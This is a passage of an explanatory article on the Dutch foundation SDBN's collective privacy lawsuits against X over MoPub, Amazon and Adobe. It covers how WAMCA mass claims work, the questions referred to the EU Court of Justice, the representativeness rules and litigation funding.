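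Ruhaak was chair of Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland (SDBN) by November 2022, when it announced the first of these cases. She explains the claims in public. In SDBN's draft press release *Mass Claim against Twitter* (2022), she called the scale of the infringement "dizzying" and added, "We don't want to be for sale." Law firms run the cases, with AKD acting against Amazon and Scott+Scott against Adobe. Little is known about her part in the legal work.

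SDBN is a non-profit and pays for its cases with money from outside funders. The public extracts from its summonses do not name them.

### How a Dutch mass claim works

The WAMCA, which came into force in January 2020, allows a foundation to claim damages in a Dutch court for people affected by a company's unlawful conduct. Previously, a foundation could ask the court to declare the conduct unlawful but could not claim damages.

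The foundation must first try to settle. If that fails, it serves a summons on the company and files an extract in a public register, so that other organisations can decide whether to sue over the same events. The court examines whether the case is admissible before it considers whether the company broke the law. The foundation must safeguard the interests of the people it represents and have enough support among them, and its directors must not stand to profit from the case. The individual claims must also be similar enough for a court to decide together.

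The court then appoints an exclusive representative, which acts for the whole group even if several organisations have sued. Members can leave the group by writing to the court within a fixed period. SDBN proposed three months in the Amazon and Adobe cases. The judgment binds everyone who stays, but if the parties settle, members get a second chance to withdraw.

If the court admits SDBN's case against X, a person who used the weather app Buienradar in 2019 and does nothing will share in any damages, even if they have never heard of SDBN. But if SDBN loses on the merits, they cannot bring the same claim themselves.

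### The case against X

The case began with an outcry in Norway over data trading through the dating app Grindr, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. The outcry drew attention to MoPub, an advertising platform then owned by Twitter (now X). An SDBN spokesperson said that privacy campaigners looked into it further at their conferences, where the scale of the trade became clear, and that lawyers then took it up.

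Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland (SDBN) sets out its allegations about MoPub in *Uittreksel dagvaarding in een WAMCA-procedure*, the public extract from its summons. According to the extract, app makers who wanted advertising income installed MoPub's software development kit, a package of ready-made code. Whenever an app had advertising space to fill, the kit sent data about the user to MoPub, which passed it on to many companies that bought space for advertisers, so that they could match the advert to the person. Users could see the advert but not which companies had received their data.

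According to SDBN, this went on from October 2013 until January 2022 in more than 30,000 apps, including Duolingo, Grindr, religious and medical apps, and children's games. MoPub also collected data about people who had never had a Twitter account.

Twitter did not give SDBN the usage figures it asked for, so the foundation paid a research firm that tracks the app industry. The foundation had trouble finding one because most such firms depend on companies like Twitter. From the firm's data, SDBN estimated that at least 10 million adults and 1 million children in the Netherlands had used the apps, for a total of about 53 million sessions a day. That is about 4.8 sessions per person per day, or about 1,760 a year, which SDBN rounds up to "almost 2,000". The yearly total for the whole group is about 19 billion.

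The research firm measured how often people used the apps, and SDBN assumes that each session sent data to MoPub. The average also hides large differences between someone who checked the weather once a week and someone who played Wordfeud every evening. Only Twitter has the records that could show what MoPub received, and SDBN wants the court to order Twitter to produce them.

SDBN launched its campaign, "Je staat te koop" ("You are for sale"), on 8 November 2022. People could register their support online for free. GRRR, the agency behind the campaign, explains in *Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland Twitter to court* that signatures would help convince the judge that something had to be done. Because the complaint was about targeted advertising, the agency avoided using it and relied on newspapers, magazines and press coverage, although it also bought adverts on search terms. After *Trouw*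 put the story on its front page, people searched Google for ways to support the case.

In a newspaper interview reported by NL Times (2022), Ruhaak argued that the data trade could lead to discrimination against women who want to have children. GRRR gives the example of a pregnant woman who does not see certain job offers. Ruhaak did not know whether the companies behind the apps had realised that MoPub was using their apps to collect data.

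She also said that SDBN had not yet set an amount for its claim, but that courts had awarded between €250 and €2,500 per person in similar cases. For 11 million people, that would be €2.75 billion to €27.5 billion. Those awards went to people who had sued individually, so they are a poor guide to what a court would award a group of this size.

SDBN and the company exchanged several letters without reaching an agreement. On 13 September 2023, SDBN summoned X to appear before the Rotterdam District Court on 3 January 2024. SDBN is claiming damages and a share of the profits, with higher damages for children, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. It also wants X to destroy the data, identify every company that received it and ask those companies to destroy their copies. If X fails to destroy its own data on time, SDBN wants it to pay €500,000 a day.

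X did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about the summons. The Rotterdam court does not appear to have published a ruling in the case by December 2026. The period of the claim may cause difficulty, because the WAMCA covers only harmful events from 15 November 2016 onward and SDBN's claim starts three years earlier.

Another foundation, SOMI, has got further with a case against X that is unrelated to MoPub. The case concerns data breaches, targeted advertising and hate speech on X. In October 2026 the Amsterdam District Court admitted the claim and appointed SOMI exclusive representative (SOMI, 2026).

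### Amazon and Adobe

SDBN announced its second case, against Amazon, in June 2023 on behalf of about five million account holders in the Netherlands. Ruhaak said account holders had become Amazon's "most important and profitable product", according to NL Times' *Foundation sues Amazon for massive privacy violations; Compensation for every Dutch user* (2023).

Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland (SDBN) alleges in its extract from the Amazon summons, *Uittreksel van dagvaarding ex artikel 1018c lid 2 Rv*, that Amazon follows account holders on its own sites and elsewhere on the internet and combines the results into detailed profiles. It says that Amazon often places tracking cookies, small files used to recognise a browser, before a visitor has clicked anything in the consent banner, so refusing comes too late to prevent this. SDBN also had several account holders ask Amazon for the data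 it had gathered about them through cookies. Amazon sent each its standard overview, which did not include that data.

Amazon's lawyers agreed to talk, but a meeting in September 2023 produced no settlement, and SDBN served the summons on 18 October. Amazon had not yet responded to the substance of the allegations. The court has since been considering whether SDBN may bring the case.

To support its claim, SDBN cited a €746 million fine that Luxembourg's data protection authority had imposed on Amazon in 2021. Amazon contested the fine, which no longer stands. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026), in August 2026 the authority was preparing a new decision with its counterparts in the other 26 EU countries. Until the new decision is issued, SDBN has to rely more heavily on its own research.

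The Adobe case is about Audience Manager, a product that companies use to build profiles of internet users. While a web page loads, software auctions its advertising space within milliseconds. Advertisers use the profiles to identify visitors who fit their target group, and bid more to reach them. Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland (SDBN) alleges in its *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2023) that Adobe's cookies collect data for these profiles without valid consent, including on the website of the Dutch tax authority.

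SDBN is claiming damages for about seven million people, according to Techzine's *Adobe sued in mass claim for illegal tracking*. The group includes anyone who generally clicks "accept all". SDBN argues that this is not valid consent, because nobody can clearly understand what the long list of companies behind the banner will do with the data.

Adobe rejected liability in September 2023, saying it acts mainly as a processor, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions. Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and Adobe says its business customers make those decisions. SDBN answers that Adobe is a controller too, possibly jointly with those customers. If the court agrees with Adobe, people would have to pursue the websites instead, which would be much harder to do in one case.

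SDBN served the summons on 13 December 2023, and the first court date was 27 March 2024. It is unclear how far the case has got since then.

### The questions for the EU Court of Justice

The Amazon case has become important well beyond the Netherlands. In late 2024 the Rotterdam court decided to ask the EU Court of Justice how the WAMCA fits with the GDPR, Privacy-Web (2024) reported. It made the referral on 23 July 2025, according to Houthoff's *Recent developments in data protection August 2025* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, and the EU court received it on 1 August as Case C-523/25. The full text is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025). In plainer words, the Rotterdam court asks:

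1. May the Netherlands set admissibility requirements for these organisations beyond those in Article 80(1) of the GDPR?
2. Are the WAMCA's own requirements acceptable, in particular that the claims be similar and the organisation representative?
3. Does the GDPR require an organisation to have a track record in data protection, or to do more than Dutch law demands in experience and expertise?
4. May an organisation claim damages for people who have not instructed it to do so?
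5. How much does it matter that those people can opt out, once after the court appoints the representative and again if there is a settlement?

A strict track-record requirement would be awkward for SDBN because, when it sued Amazon, it was less than two years old and had started its only other lawsuit five weeks earlier.

The question about instructions, which the GDPR calls mandates, matters most. Article 80(1), which Funke discussed in his opinion on data trusts, lets people give a mandate to a qualifying non-profit, and national law may allow the non-profit to claim damages for them. Article 80(2) lets member states allow organisations to act without a mandate, but it mentions only complaints to regulators and court action to enforce people's rights, and leaves out the article on damages. One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, adds that an organisation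 "may not be allowed" to claim compensation without a mandate.

That wording counts against SDBN but is not decisive. Recitals are not binding, and "may not be allowed" could mean that a country may refuse such claims but doesn't have to. A separate EU directive on collective actions for consumers covers GDPR violations and lets member states choose between opt-in and opt-out. The court could also treat staying in the group as a silent mandate. That is reasonable for someone who has read about the case and decided to stay, but much less so for the Buienradar user who has never heard of it.

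If the court requires a mandate, SDBN could claim damages under the GDPR only for people who have given it one. More than 13,000 people had signed up when SDBN filed the Amazon case, according to the trade publication Global Data Review, compared with five million account holders. SDBN has also based its claims on Dutch law, including the telecommunications rules on cookies and the general law on unlawful acts. It might continue on those grounds for the whole group.

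In a case that several organisations brought against TikTok, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has already paused the GDPR claims until the EU court answers the Rotterdam questions, but let the other claims continue, according to the law firm CMS. Houthoff describes the pause more narrowly, as concerning the Dutch court's jurisdiction over the GDPR claims. Either way, part of the TikTok case can continue, though it may be hard to keep the two parts separate when they concern the same data.

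The EU court had not answered by 3 August 2026, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026), and it does not appear to have answered by early December.

### How much support a foundation needs

The Dutch Supreme Court took a stricter view of representativeness in a ruling of 17 July 2026, the main subject of Houthoff's article. Another foundation, The Privacy Collective, had sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce for €10 billion on behalf of ten million internet users. The Amsterdam District Court found that the foundation did not sufficiently represent them. The appeal court disagreed, partly because people had clicked "like" on the foundation's website.

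The Supreme Court held that the appeal court had set the threshold too low by accepting support from a "not insignificant" number of people. A sufficiently large share of the group has to support the claim, because the judgment will bind the whole group. The appeal court should also have checked whether the likes were anonymous and came from people in the group. The Court of Appeal in The Hague must now reconsider the foundation's support.

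The Supreme Court did not set a percentage, and people do not have to become members or register. If a foundation's supporters are a balanced reflection of the whole group, a court may infer that enough of the others support the claim too. Statements of support from other organisations can also count.

The 13,000 people who had signed up for SDBN's case against Amazon at the start were only about 0.26% of the account holders. This small share may matter less if they resemble the other account holders in age, background and use of Amazon, but people who register for a privacy claim probably care more about privacy than most. SDBN still has time to find more supporters, because courts must assess admissibility as things stand when they decide.

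If the EU court rules that the Netherlands may not add requirements to the GDPR, the Dutch test of representativeness could disappear for GDPR claims. But the court could also rule in the same judgment that every claimant has to give a mandate, which would be much harder to meet.

### Outside funding and people who never signed up

Osborne Clarke's *Litigation funding in class actions under the WAMCA* explains why foundations use outside funders, which pay the costs of a case in return for part of the proceeds. Foundations rarely have enough money for these cases, and registration or membership fees do not raise enough. Dutch lawyers may not, in principle, work entirely for a share of the winnings.

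Critics object that an investor who funds a case can profit from the claims of people who never agreed to the arrangement. Ruhaak's definition of a data trust excluded trustees with a profit motive. Dutch law applies a similar rule to SDBN's directors, but a funder invests to make money. It might prefer a quick cash settlement to a long fight to make a company destroy its data. In the Adobe case, SDBN wants Adobe to pay the funder's costs. If the court refuses, SDBN asks for permission to deduct the funder's fee from the damages before paying the group.

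Courts can limit both the fee and the funder's influence. In the TikTok case, the Amsterdam District Court required changes to the funding agreements before it would admit the organisations, because it was concerned about control of the proceedings and excessive fees. Its guideline was that funders should receive no more than five times their investment, according to the blog Conflict of Laws. Ploum's *Netherlands Litigation Funding* explains that the court was wary of a fixed percentage that applies regardless of the size of the award or the group.

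Suppose a funder invests €5 million in the Amazon case and the court awards €250 to each of five million people, or €1.25 billion in total. A 25% fee would be €312.5 million, more than sixty times the investment. Under the guideline, the funder would receive at most €25 million, or €5 from each person's €250. The limit keeps the fee in proportion, but complying with it does not establish whether the funder influenced the decision to settle. SOMI had to satisfy the court about the funder's influence before it could proceed against X.

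Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland (SDBN) replies to such criticism that nobody would sue alone. In its summons against X, it calls the harm *strooischade*, or scattered damage, meaning that each person loses little but the total is large. A few hundred euros would not pay for a lawyer, let alone the research SDBN had to buy to find out which apps contained MoPub's code. Without a collective claim, it argues, the company keeps what it earned.

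A regulator could impose a fine instead, but a fine does not compensate anyone. SDBN also argues that regulators have too little influence on the largest technology companies. The Luxembourg case partly supports that argument, since the authority was working on a new decision five years after its fine.

This is a strong argument for suing together, but it does not by itself justify including people who have not signed up. Registration is free and takes little effort, so SDBN could act only for those who want it to. But 13,000 people at €250 each would be owed €3.25 million, less than the funder in the example invested, and Amazon would have much less to fear from losing. Many affected people also do not know they have a claim, because they never saw the companies that received their data.
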